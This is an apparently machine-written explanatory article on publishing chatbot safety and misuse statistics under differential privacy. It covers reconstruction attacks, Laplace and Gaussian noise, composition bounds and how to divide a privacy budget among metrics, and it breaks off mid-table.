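# Differentially private monitoring of chatbot logs: measuring safety and misuse, and dividing the privacy budget

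## What can a total over chat logs reveal, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differentially private monitoring is a way to publish statistics about how people use an AI chatbot while keeping a fixed numerical limit on how much those statistics reveal about any one conversation or person. A company starts with its interaction log, the stored record of users' conversations with the chatbot. It computes aggregate metrics from the log, which are counts, rates or averages over many conversations, such as the number that an automatic classifier flags as fraud. It then adds a small random error to each metric before publishing it. Differential privacy, a definition that the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published in 2006, determines how large that error must be.

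Most companies want several metrics from the same log, and every published figure uses up part of the privacy budget, the limit on overall privacy loss. Much of the difficulty lies in dividing this budget, but the basic problem arises even with a single total.

### Who wants the figures

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every day. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, say that both providers and the public have reason to want statistics about that use. Providers hope to improve their services or enforce safety policies. A provider's safety staff need to know, for instance, whether last week's change to the model reduced the number of successful attempts to trick it or only made it refuse more often. Outside researchers want to check the provider's claims.

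OpenAI has published some figures of this kind for ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how it changed its default model to respond better to people in distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the company's estimates that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent show indicators of suicide or self-harm, and 0.15 percent show signs of emotional dependence. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI warned that the estimates are rough and that the categories overlap.

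The public gets less information on other matters. NPR (2026) asked OpenAI how many people had signed up for Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person the user has chosen when the chatbot detects a serious safety risk. A spokesperson cited "good adoption" but gave no number. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, which put their average at under 15 minutes a day, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. On the same day the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's alerts to parents often came late or not at all when teenage accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI disputed the test, which used little more than a dozen accounts that the group had set up. Anyone without access to the logs has to rely on samples of about that size.

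### Why an exact total is not safe

Exact counts over chat logs can reveal what one user talked about, even when no count identifies anyone by itself. Suppose a company reports 2,000 conversations about self-harm, deletes one conversation at a user's request, and then publishes a corrected count of 1,999. Anyone who knows who made the request now knows that the conversation was about self-harm. This is a differencing attack, in which the attacker subtracts one exact count from another that differs only by one person's data. The attack also works without a deletion. If a city has only one subscriber to a certain plan, an attacker can compare the count for all users in the city with the count for all users there except those on that plan. A ban on publishing small counts doesn't prevent this, because both counts can be in the thousands. OpenDP's *CS208 Annotated Bibliography*, a university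 reading list, includes a real case, Ziv's 2013 differencing attack on the Israeli census.

Adding a little error to each count stops simple subtraction, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that it does not stop an attacker who can collect many counts. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two attacks from that work. In a chatbot version, the attacker knows ordinary facts about each of n conversations (country, hour, language, device) and wants to learn one secret bit about each, namely whether the classifier flagged it for self-harm. He may ask only for totals, such as the number of flagged conversations in Portuguese on Tuesday evening, and may not single out anyone by name.

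In the first attack he asks for the number of flagged conversations in every possible subset of the n, and receives answers that may each be wrong by up to E. He then writes down any list of guessed bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, since the true one fits. His list can miss at most 2E of the conversations that the classifier flagged. One of his questions covered exactly the missed conversations, and his list gives a total of zero for them. The true total and his total are both within E of the same published answer, so the true total is at most 2E. The same argument limits the false flags on his list to 2E, so he has at most 4E bits wrong. With 100 conversations and answers wrong by up to 5, he gets at least 80 right.

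This attack is impractical because even 100 conversations have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. The second attack needs only about as many randomly chosen questions as there are conversations, and it finds the list with linear programming, an ordinary optimisation method. However, it needs more accurate answers. The number of bits the attacker gets wrong grows with the square of E, so the attack works as long as E stays well below the square root of n. For a million conversations, that square root is 1,000, and answers off by 100 would leave the attacker wrong on something like 10,000 bits, up to a constant factor, and right on the rest.

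Five totals a week are far fewer than a million questions, so a company that publishes only those mainly has to worry about differencing. A public dashboard that breaks each metric down by country, language, hour and subscription type also risks reconstruction. Cohen and colleagues note that questions combining a few attributes in this way are among those that permit it, and an attacker who targets the 200 conversations from one small country needs hundreds of answers, not a million. Some of the same researchers carried out such attacks on Diffix, a commercial system whose designers meant it to block them with less noise than the theory calls for. The US Census Bureau ran a much larger reconstruction in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for publications from the 2020 census.

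Error just large enough to defeat reconstruction can still leave many records exposed. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a company picks half the records at random, computes all its statistics from that half and doubles them. An attacker could not reconstruct three quarters of the secret bits, because the statistics contain nothing about the other half. But the statistics could expose everything about the half that the company kept.

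### The definition

Differential privacy takes a different approach: it compares what the company would publish with a given conversation in the log and without it. In the journal version of the 2006 work, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, start from pairs of neighbouring data sets, two data sets of which one contains everything in the other plus one more unit of data. The unit is the thing that the guarantee protects as a whole, the privacy unit. For now it is one conversation; a later section takes up the case of the person who has many. A procedure M that takes a log and publishes something is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring logs x and x′ and every set S of possible publications,

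Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the random choices that M makes. The definition does not assume that the data are random or that the attacker knows little about them. Since x and x′ are interchangeable, the bound works in both directions: adding or removing a conversation can neither raise nor lower the chance of any published result by more than a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. Some works define neighbours by replacing one unit with another instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so a procedure with ε under the first definition has at most 2ε under the second, and values of ε from the two conventions are comparable only after conversion.

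Publishing an exact count is not differentially private for any ε. If the log holds 40 requests for help with biological weapons, the probability of publishing "40" is 1. Without one of those requests, the probability is 0, and no finite factor times 0 equals 1. Any useful procedure therefore needs randomness.

By Bayes' rule, the factor limits how much a published result can change an attacker's odds. Suppose he knows every other conversation in the log and wants to know whether it also contains one from a particular person on a particular subject. A result published at ε = 1 can multiply his odds by at most 2.72. A starting probability of 50 percent can therefore rise to at most 73 percent, and one of 0.1 percent to at most 0.27 percent. If he uses a test with a 5 percent false positive rate, it can detect the conversation at most 13.6 percent of the time when it is in the log. These are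 worst-case limits, and most published values will change his odds by less.

A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small term δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows the original bound to be exceeded by up to δ. This term should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. For example, a procedure that publishes each conversation in full with a probability of one in a million satisfies the weaker definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, but on a log of a million conversations it exposes an average of one each time it runs. Dwork and colleagues call the thinking behind such a procedure a "lottery" philosophy. The noise described next does not need δ.

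### One metric at ε = 1

An invented chatbot, the example service, records 1,000,000 conversations in one week, and the company allows a total ε of 1 for everything it publishes about them. It wants five yes/no metrics, each a count of the conversations that a classifier flags. One conversation can count toward several metrics. For example, someone may try to talk the model out of its rules (a jailbreak attempt), ask about a pathogen, and get a refusal.

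| Metric | True count | Share of conversations | An error of 3, relative to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30,000 | 3% | 0.01% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Self-harm conversations | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Requests for help with fraud | 400 | 0.04% | 0.75% |
| Requests about biological weapons | 40 | 0.004% | 7.5% |

Suppose the company publishes only the last of these and uses the whole budget for it. It first needs the metric's sensitivity, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the metric. Adding or removing a conversation changes a count of conversations by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The sensitivity depends only on the question, so the company can find it without looking at the data, and it is the same for a log of a thousand conversations or a billion.

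Next the company draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b). The density peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and the scale b sets its width. Following the rule that Dwork and colleagues prove, the company sets b to the sensitivity divided by ε, which here is 1/1 = 1. It then publishes the true count plus the random number.

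This meets the definition. If a log holds 40 such requests and its neighbour holds 39, publishing a value t requires noise of t − 40 for the first log and t − 39 for the second. These amounts differ in distance from zero by at most 1, so their probability densities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε. The bound holds for every t, and therefore for every set of values.

The probability that Laplace noise with scale b exceeds some size t in either direction is e^(−t/b). This probability is 5 percent when t = b × ln 20, or about 3b. At ε = 1, where b = 1, the published count is therefore within about ±3 of the true count 95 percent of the time. If the company publishes 41, a reader who knows the scale can put the true count between 38 and 44 with that confidence. The company can publish the scale too, because the privacy protection does not depend on keeping the method secret.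 A stricter ε of 0.1 would raise the scale to 10 and the error to about ±30, so readers could hardly distinguish 40 requests from 10 or 70.

The last column of the table shows what the same error of 3 would mean for each metric if the company published only that metric. The error is negligible for refusals. For requests about biological weapons it is noticeable, but small enough for most decisions. Gary Howarth, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an author of its March 2025 guidelines on differential privacy, notes that small groups in data tend to stand out and may need more noise. In a plain count, the noise is the same size for every group, so the relative error is larger for small groups. If the company publishes all five metrics from the same log, the privacy losses add up, and it can no longer give each metric an ε of 1.

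### What may happen to the figure afterwards

Anyone, including the company, can process the noisy figure further without weakening the privacy guarantee. They can round 41.3 to 41, replace a negative result with zero, divide by the round million conversations the company has already announced, draw a chart, or combine the figure with facts from elsewhere. This is because any later result occurs exactly when the noisy figure falls into some set of values, and the definition of differential privacy already bounds the probability of every such set. Knop and Liu rely on this post-processing rule in their system for chat logs, where a language model writes summaries from differentially private keywords without seeing the conversations.

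The rule covers only steps that don't use the log again. If an analyst compares the noisy count with the true one, decides that an error of 6 is too large and draws new noise, the analyst has used the log a second time, and the guarantee at ε = 1 no longer holds. Publishing the same count every hour with fresh noise has the same problem, because a reader could average away the noise. Each such release must count against the privacy budget.

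### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy allows published statistics to reveal facts about people in general. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, but it would have harmed her just as much if her data had been left out. Chatbot metrics can cause the same kind of harm. If a company publishes that users who write at three in the morning raise self-harm unusually often, an employer can think worse of anyone who is awake at that hour, including people who have never opened the app. Under the definition, this is legitimate learning. Some readers will find that too permissive, but statistics that revealed nothing about people would be useless to safety staff.

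Nor does the noise correct the classifier. If it flags novelists who research a poisoning, the private count includes them, to within ±3.

The largest gap in differential privacy's protection is the log itself. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a blog post by Joseph Near and David Darais, calls the usual arrangement the central model, in which a trusted curator holds all the raw data and adds noise only to the published output. Differential privacy therefore gives no protection if someone breaks into the curator's server or the curator reads the conversations out of curiosity. Another NIST page draws the guarantee as a pyramid, with the value of ε as the small block at the top, security in the middle and data collection at the bottom. Each level depends on the ones beneath it.

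The alternative is the local model, in which each person's device adds noise before sending anything. Google and Apple have both collected usage data this way. The added noise makes totals much less accurate. In the example service, software on the user's device would report each conversation's yes/no flag correctly with a probability of 73 percent and reverse it otherwise, which is what ε = 1 allows. Over a million conversations, the estimated count would have a 95 percent error of about ±1,900 instead of ±3. The company could still measure refusals, but it could barely tell 2,000 self-harm conversations from none and could not detect the 40 requests about biological weapons. NIST describes a milder case, in which Apple's figures on emoji use are informative only for the most popular emojis.

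The local model poses a further difficulty for a hosted chatbot because the company's servers must receive the text to answer it. The company can therefore keep a log, however it computes its statistics. Choosing ε does not settle how long to store the conversations or who may open them.

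## How does the privacy cost add up over several metrics?

With its whole budget of ε = 1, the example service can publish its count of 40 requests about biological weapons to within about ±3. But its safety staff want five counts from the same conversations. Under sequential composition, results computed from the same log have a combined ε of at most the sum of their separate ε values, so five counts at ε = 1 each can have a combined ε of 5. At that total, an attacker's suspicion that starts at 0.1 percent can rise to 12.9 percent, compared with 0.27 percent at ε = 1.

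To keep the total at 1, the company can give each count an ε of 0.2. The scale of the Laplace noise then rises from 1 to 5, and the 95 percent error rises from about ±3 to about ±15. An error of 15 hardly matters for the 30,000 refusals, since it is only 0.05 percent of them, but it is nearly 4 percent of the fraud count. The published number of requests about biological weapons could easily fall between 25 and 55.

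### Why the costs add

The proof takes a few lines. Let x and x′ be neighbouring logs, and let y₁, …, y₅ be any five figures that the company might publish. Because the company draws fresh noise for each count, the probability of publishing all five together is the product of the five separate probabilities. The ratio between the two logs is therefore a product too:

Pr[y₁, …, y₅ from x] / Pr[y₁, …, y₅ from x′] = (Pr[y₁ from x] / Pr[y₁ from x′]) × … × (Pr[y₅ from x] / Pr[y₅ from x′]) ≤ e^ε₁ × … × e^ε₅ = e^(ε₁ + … + ε₅).

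By definition, each ratio in the product is at most e raised to that count's ε, so the product is at most e raised to the sum of the εs. With continuous noise such as Laplace noise, probability densities replace probabilities. Each count needs fresh noise because if the company added the same random number to two counts, a reader could subtract one from the other and learn the exact difference between the true counts.

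Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives this proof and shows that no other proof could reach a smaller total, as long as a single conversation can count toward every metric. Suppose all five classifiers flag the same conversation, so that removing it would lower each count by one. If all five noisy figures land above the true counts, each is e^0.2 times as likely with the conversation in the log as without it. Multiplying the five ratios gives exactly e¹.

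That outcome requires all five random errors to be positive, which happens once in 32 releases. With a hundred metrics, the probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the plain sum would include the privacy loss from an event that will almost certainly never happen. The tighter methods below all save privacy budget by ignoring such unlikely events.

### Choosing questions one at a time

Safety staff rarely fix all their questions in advance. If the fraud count looks high on Monday, they may ask on Tuesday how many of those conversations came from new accounts. The ε values still add up when a later question depends on an earlier answer. Whatever the first answer y₁ was, the second query is ε₂-differentially private. The probability of publishing both answers is the probability of y₁ times the probability of y₂ given y₁. Between neighbouring logs, these two probabilities change by factors of at most e^ε₁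 and e^ε₂, so their product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂).

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) describes the general case as a game. In each round, an attacker sees every earlier result and then picks the question, the noise procedure and the pair of neighbouring logs. Even then, the sum of the privacy parameters across rounds limits what the attacker can learn.

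This works because differential privacy bounds the ratio for every possible log. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) shows how a weaker guarantee that covers only typical data can fail. In a chatbot version of its example, one procedure publishes every conversation's self-harm flag, but reverses each flag with a probability slightly under one half. A second procedure takes a user's list of guessed flags and returns the entire log only if the list matches the truth noticeably better than chance. If the flags are random, a user is very unlikely to guess a list that good, so the second procedure looks safe by itself. But the first procedure's output is such a list, so anyone who runs the two in order gets the log. The second procedure is not differentially private, because in some logs changing a single conversation moves the match across the threshold.

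Privacy costs also add up when separate parties publish metrics from the same log without consulting each other. If the company's metrics have a total cost of 1 and an outside researcher's have a total cost of 1, the combined cost is at most 2. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) extends the rules to question-and-answer sessions that run at the same time, where an attacker could use an answer from one session to choose a question in another. The parties therefore don't need to coordinate for the combined guarantee to hold, but someone has to track the combined cost to keep it within a fixed limit.

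### Asking the same question a hundred times

An attacker who repeats a question can show that the privacy loss really does add up. Suppose the company answers "how many requests about biological weapons?" at ε = 1 each time, with fresh noise and no limit on the number of questions. Each answer has a standard deviation of 1.41, but the average of a hundred answers has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the attacker can round it and will almost always get the true count of 40. By the sum rule, the hundred answers have a total ε of 100, which guarantees essentially no privacy.

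The company could store its first answer and return it every time. Steinke and Ullman point out that this blocks simple repetition, but an attacker can still ask different questions that reveal the same information. He might ask for the count in Portuguese and the count in all other languages, then the count on phones and the count on all other devices. Each pair adds up to the same total, with new noise. Averaging a hundred such pairs would give him an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.2, so rounding it would still probably give the exact total. Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attacks are a more general version of this idea.

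If all the answers share a total ε of 1, repeating a question no longer helps the attacker. Each of 100 answers gets an ε of 0.01, and its noise has a standard deviation of 141. Averaging the answers reduces that to 14, which is still ten times the noise in a single answer that uses the whole budget.

### Tighter ways to count

The plain sum requires only the ε of each metric. To get a tighter bound, the company has to accept a small δ and look at how often large privacy losses occur. The privacy loss of a published result is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the true log and its probability under a neighbouring log. It is positive when the result is more likely under the true log and negative when it is more likely under the neighbouring one.

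Suppose the company runs a hundred classifiers and publishes each count at ε = 0.1. Each count has a privacy loss between −0.1 and +0.1, and the plain sum of 10 assumes that every loss reaches +0.1. Steinke shows that the average loss of an ε-private result is at most ε²/2, or 0.005 here, because some results must have a negative loss. The total over a hundred counts therefore averages at most 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 1. A total of 10 would be almost ten standard deviations above the average.

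Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. In the slightly sharper form that Steinke proves, results with costs ε₁, …, ε_k together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any δ above zero, with

ε = ½ (ε₁² + … + ε_k²) + √(2 ln(1/δ) × (ε₁² + … + ε_k²)).

The first term accounts for the average privacy loss, and the second for the chance that the loss is above average. For a hundred counts, each with ε = 0.1, and δ = 0.000001, the formula gives 0.5 + 5.26, or about 5.8, compared with 10 for the plain sum.

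With only a few metrics, advanced composition gives a larger total than simple addition. For five counts at ε = 0.2 each, it gives 2.45, while addition gives 1. At this δ, advanced composition can't beat addition with fewer than 28 metrics of equal ε. Both totals are valid, so a company can calculate both and use the smaller.

Kairouz and colleagues found the smallest total privacy loss that anyone can prove from the ε and δ of each result alone. They treat the attacker as running a statistical test with two error rates, false alarms and missed detections, and work out exactly how small the attacker can make both after k results. If each result has δ = 0, then in the worst case it adds a loss of either +ε or −ε. The probability of +ε is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5 percent at ε = 0.1. The total loss is then a random walk with a slight upward drift, and its probabilities come from the binomial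 distribution.

For the hundred classifiers, this optimal bound is about 4.8. Kairouz and colleagues also prove that it is exact for counts with geometric noise, the whole-number version of Laplace noise, so no analysis could lower it for that mechanism. For five counts at 0.2, the bound only lowers the total from 1 to 0.99998, because all five losses reach their maximum about 5 percent of the time and a δ of one in a million is too small to cover that.

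With unequal ε values, the walk has steps of different lengths, and an exact calculation may have to consider every combination. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that this problem is #P-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast exact method for it. They also gave a fast way to approximate the answer to any desired precision. A company with five metrics has only 32 combinations to check, so the difficulty matters little in practice. In Murtagh and Vadhan's comparisons, the advanced composition formula gave totals 30 to 40 percent above the optimum, and a simpler formula from Kairouz and colleagues gave totals about 20 percent above it.

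The example with a hundred classifiers shows similar gaps:

| Method, for 100 counts with δ = 0.000001 | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Plain sum (needs no δ) | 10 |
| Advanced composition, original 2010 formula | 6.3 |
| Advanced composition, Steinke's form | 5.8 |
| Optimal bound from the ε values | 4.8 |
| Gaussian noise of the same variance, exact formula | 3.3 |

The last row is lower because it takes into account which noise the company added, while the optimal bound assumes the worst procedure that has a given ε.

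### Gaussian noise and zero-concentrated differential privacy

Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, with density (1/√(2πσ²)) × e^(−y²/2σ²) at y, where σ is the standard deviation. It does not satisfy the original definition of differential privacy for any ε. If one log holds 40 requests about biological weapons and its neighbour holds 39, the ratio between the densities of their noisy counts at a published value t is e^((2t − 79)/2σ²), which grows without limit as t increases. But very large values of t are extremely rare, and a company that accepts a small δ can ignore them.

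Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a definition that limits the average privacy loss and how widely the loss can spread around it. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds*, reduced it to one number, ρ, and named their version zero-concentrated differential privacy. A procedure satisfies it if the privacy loss Z between any two neighbouring logs meets

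E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0,

where E is the average over the procedure's random choices. In rough terms, large losses must be no more common than under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Gaussian noise has exactly that loss distribution, with ρ = 1/(2σ²) for a count of sensitivity 1. A result with a pure ε also qualifies, with ρ = ε²/2, so one account can hold both kinds.

The ρ values of separate results add exactly, including when the staff choose each question after seeing earlier answers. Only at the end does the company convert the sum into the usual terms, with the standard formula

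ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The method is efficient because the analyst computes ε and δ only at the end. Bun and Steinke point out that stating an ε and δ for each Gaussian count first, then applying advanced composition, overestimates the total privacy loss even in this simple case.

Rényi differential privacy is more flexible than zero-concentrated differential privacy. Instead of a single ρ, it records a bound on privacy loss for each order α, a number above 1 that determines how heavily rare, large losses count in the average. Zero-concentrated differential privacy is the special case in which the bound at every order α is ρα. When a company releases several metrics, their bounds at the same order add (John D. Cook, 2020). The extra flexibility helps when the company calculates its metrics from a random sample of the log, because sampling reduces the privacy loss only up to a certain order,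 and a single ρ describes that badly. Software for training neural networks under differential privacy uses Rényi accounting for the same reason. A company that only publishes plain counts from the full log has little need for it.

Numerical accountants are programs that track the full distribution of the privacy loss instead of a summary of it. The loss of several independent results is the sum of their separate losses, so the program combines their distributions by convolution. To do this quickly, it rounds each distribution to a fine grid and uses Fourier transforms. According to Steinke, these methods come arbitrarily close to the optimum, and therefore do better than ρ or the Rényi orders. However, the company must specify the noise in every release exactly, and a reader can no longer check the total by hand.

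### Where Gaussian noise overtakes Laplace noise

Suppose a fixed privacy budget is split evenly among the metrics. If their ε values are simply added, the Laplace noise on each metric grows in proportion to the number of metrics, because doubling that number halves the ε for each and doubles the noise scale. Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of metrics, because its privacy parameter ρ is inversely proportional to the variance. Doubling the number of metrics halves the ρ for each, which doubles the variance and raises the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.41.

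At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, Gaussian noise has a larger standard deviation than Laplace noise for up to 14 counts, and a smaller one for 15 or more. At these values, ln(1/δ) is 13.82, and the standard conversion gives a total ρ of about 0.0175. With k counts, k/(2σ²) must equal that total, so σ is about 5.35 × √k. Laplace noise with scale k has a standard deviation of 1.41 × k. The two are equal when k = 1/(4ρ), or about 14.3.

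| Number of counts | Laplace noise, plain sum (standard deviation) | Gaussian noise, standard conversion (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| 14 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 37.8 |
| 100 | 141.4 | 53.5 |

Laplace noise has a smaller standard deviation than Gaussian noise for up to 14 metrics, and a larger one from 15 on. Gaussian noise already has the smaller 95 percent error at 13 metrics, because large errors are rarer under a bell curve. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) lists these lighter tails among the advantages of Gaussian noise over Laplace noise.

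The number 14 also depends on a conversion that is convenient but slightly loose. For Gaussian noise there is an exact formula:

δ = Φ̄((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε × Φ̄((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

where Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds z. With this formula σ falls to about 4.2 × √k, and the crossover moves down to 9 metrics.

Correlating the noise can reduce it further. *Better Gaussian Mechanism using Correlated Noise* (2024) describes a method that adds one shared random number to all the counts, which lets the company add less separate noise to each. The standard deviation then grows with (√k + 1)/2 instead of √k, so with many counts it falls by nearly half. The method relies on the fact that adding a conversation to the log can only raise counts, never lower them. With the exact formula, five counts would each have a standard deviation of 6.8, just under the 7.1 of Laplace noise.

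Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of metrics, k, when the privacy losses are simply added up. In *Composition Basics* (2022), Steinke applies advanced composition to Laplace noise and gets square-root growth instead. For a hundred counts at the same ε and δ, this lowers its standard deviation from 141 to 76, compared with 54 for Gaussian noise under the standard conversion. Kairouz and colleagues argue that there is nothing special about the Gaussian for composition, since other kinds of noise reach the same privacy with similar variance. *Count on Your Elders* (2025) proves that Laplace noise of comparable variance can always replace Gaussian noise at the same ε and δ, and that Laplace noise has the smaller variance once δ is small enough. Comparable variances can still differ by a constant factor. In the hundred-count example, Laplace noise has 1.4 times the standard deviation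 of Gaussian noise, which is a good reason for a company with many metrics to prefer Gaussian noise.

Software can hide the choice between Laplace and Gaussian noise. OpenDP's *Gaussian Noise*, a documentation page for a widely used library, explains that the library uses Laplace noise when the user sets a budget in ε and Gaussian noise when the user sets one in ρ. Its example changes the setting from ε = 1 to ρ = 0.1. At δ = 0.000001, a ρ of 0.1 converts to an ε of about 2.45, so a user who switched expecting the same protection would get considerably less.

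### What a non-zero δ allows

(ε, δ)-differential privacy is often read as a limit ε that holds except with probability δ, and the definition does not restrict what happens in the exceptional cases. The lottery that publishes each conversation in full with a probability of one in a million meets the definition, although each of its failures reveals a whole conversation. Failures with Gaussian noise are much milder. With the budget above, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.017 and a standard deviation of 0.19. It exceeds 1 in about 7 of every 100 million releases, and 1.5 in about one in a million billion. Readers can't tell from ε and δ alone which kind of failure to expect, so a company that uses Gaussian noise should also publish ρ.

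For a log of a million conversations, a δ of one in a million is too large, whatever type of noise the company uses. OpenDP's lecture notes on composition suggest 2⁻⁵⁰ as an ideal. Under the standard conversion, the crossover rises from 14 metrics at a δ of one in a million to 21 at one in a billion and 35 at 2⁻⁵⁰. The δ values of separate releases add up as their ε values do, which is another reason to choose a small δ.

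For the five metrics of the example service, Laplace noise and the plain sum are the better choice. At a δ of one in a billion, even correlated Gaussian noise with the exact formula has a standard deviation of 8.9, compared with 7.1 for Laplace noise, which needs no δ. In *Shrinkwrap*, a system for querying databases that belong to several owners, Bater, He and colleagues (2018) chose simple addition over the tighter theorems because it is "general and easy to compute". The system must divide one budget among the many steps of a query. They note that any split that adds up to the total is equally private, but some splits make the system run much faster than others.

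## How can a total budget be divided among the metrics?

Every division of the budget that adds up to 1 gives the example service the same privacy guarantee, so the division affects only accuracy. A larger share for one harm's count makes it more accurate but leaves less budget for the others. With Laplace noise, a count that receives a share ε_i is within about 3/ε_i of the true value 95 percent of the time, which is ±6 for half the budget and ±30 for a tenth.

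### Equal shares, shares by importance and minimum shares

The simplest rule gives each of k metrics a share of ε/k. It requires no knowledge of the data and is a safe starting point for a company with no other basis for dividing the budget. With five metrics, each count has an error of ±15, which is 37 percent of the 40 weapons requests. Refusals get a fifth of the budget but would be precise enough with far less. If the company cut their share from 0.2 to 0.01, their error would rise to ±300, still only 1 percent of the count. Moving the freed budget to weapons requests would nearly halve their error, from ±15 to under ±8. Equal shares also make every count less accurate each time someone adds a metric. With ten metrics, each count would have an error of ±30, even if the five added metrics mattered little.

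A company can instead set shares by importance. Suppose the safety staff give 40 points out of 100 to weapons requests, 30 to self-harm and 10 to each of the others. The weapons error falls to ±7.5, or 19 percent. The self-harm error falls only from 0.75 percent to 0.5 percent, which is unlikely to affect any decision, and the fraud error doubles to 7.5 percent. A subject's importance does not determine how much accuracy it needs. Self-harm may matter as much as weapons, but the same amount of noise distorts a count of 2,000 much less than a count of 40.

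Minimum shares of the budget keep a few critical metrics accurate as others are added. The company might reserve 0.5 for weapons requests and split the remaining 0.5 equally among the other four metrics. The weapons count then has an error of ±6, however many metrics the staff add later. The other four counts have errors of ±24, which is 6 percent of the fraud count and about 1 percent or less of the rest. Minimum shares work only while few metrics have them. If the company also reserved 0.5 for self-harm, nothing would remain for the other three.

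### Shares that minimise the total error

The company can also write down what it wants to minimise and compute the shares. Let metric i have sensitivity s_i and a weight w_i that expresses how much its error matters. Laplace noise with scale s_i/ε_i has a variance, or average squared error, of 2s_i²/ε_i². The task is to minimise

2w₁s₁²/ε₁² + … + 2w_k s_k²/ε_k², subject to ε₁ + … + ε_k = ε.

The standard tool for a minimum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that multiplies the constraint. Adding λ(ε₁ + … + ε_k − ε) to the total error and setting the derivative for each ε_i to zero gives

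−4w_i s_i²/ε_i³ + λ = 0, so ε_i = (4w_i s_i²/λ)^(1/3).

The factor 4/λ is the same for every metric, and the requirement that the shares add up to ε fixes it:

ε_i = ε × (w_i s_i²)^(1/3) / [(w₁s₁²)^(1/3) + … + (w_k s_k²)^(1/3)].

Each share is thus proportional to the cube root of the product of the metric's weight and squared sensitivity. This allocation minimizes the total error because each term of the error is a convex function of its share. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the total error falls as budget is added, and at the minimum it is the same for every metric. If the rates differed, the company could lower the total error by moving a little budget from one metric to another.

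Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues (2012), in *Accurate and Efficient Private Release of Datacubes*, derived this rule for large families of counts over the same table. *Differentially Private Publication of Electricity Time Series Data in Smart Grids* (2024) does the same for metrics with equal weights but different sensitivities. In a chatbot log, the number of flagged messages, counting at most eight per conversation, would have a sensitivity of 8. It would get four times (8^(2/3)) the budget share of a yes/no count with the same weight, and would still have twice the noise.

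For Gaussian noise the variance is s_i²/(2ρ_i), where ρ_i is metric i's share of the total budget under zero-concentrated differential privacy. The same steps make ρ_i proportional to the square root of w_i s_i². With this division, Gaussian noise is still less accurate than Laplace noise for five metrics. At a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the division that minimizes squared relative error gives an error of ±11 on the weapons requests, against ±4 for Laplace noise.

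The rule gives all five metrics equal shares if their weights are equal, since each has a sensitivity of 1. To minimise the sum of squared relative errors instead, the company sets each metric's weight to one over the square of its count, which makes its share proportional to the count raised to the power −2/3. Weapons requests then receive 75% of the budget and refusals 0.9%. The sum falls to about a tenth of its value under equal shares.

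Other definitions of error change only the power to which the count is raised. The average size of Laplace noise is s_i/ε_i, without the square, so minimising average relative error gives shares proportional to the count raised to −1/2. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar square-root rule to divide a budget among the private values an AI agent uses. Its experiments with three kinds of noise showed the same pattern. Shares proportional to one over the count give every metric the same relative error.

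| Rule (total ε = 1) | Share for weapons | Refusals (30,000) | Jailbreak attempts (5,000) | Self-harm (2,000) | Fraud (400) | Weapons (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.20 | ±15 (0.05%) | ±15 (0.3%) | ±15 (0.7%) | ±15 (3.7%) | ±15 (37%) |
| By importance | 0.40 | ±30 (0.1%) | ±30 (0.6%) | ±10 (0.5%) | ±30 (7.5%) | ±7.5 (19%) |
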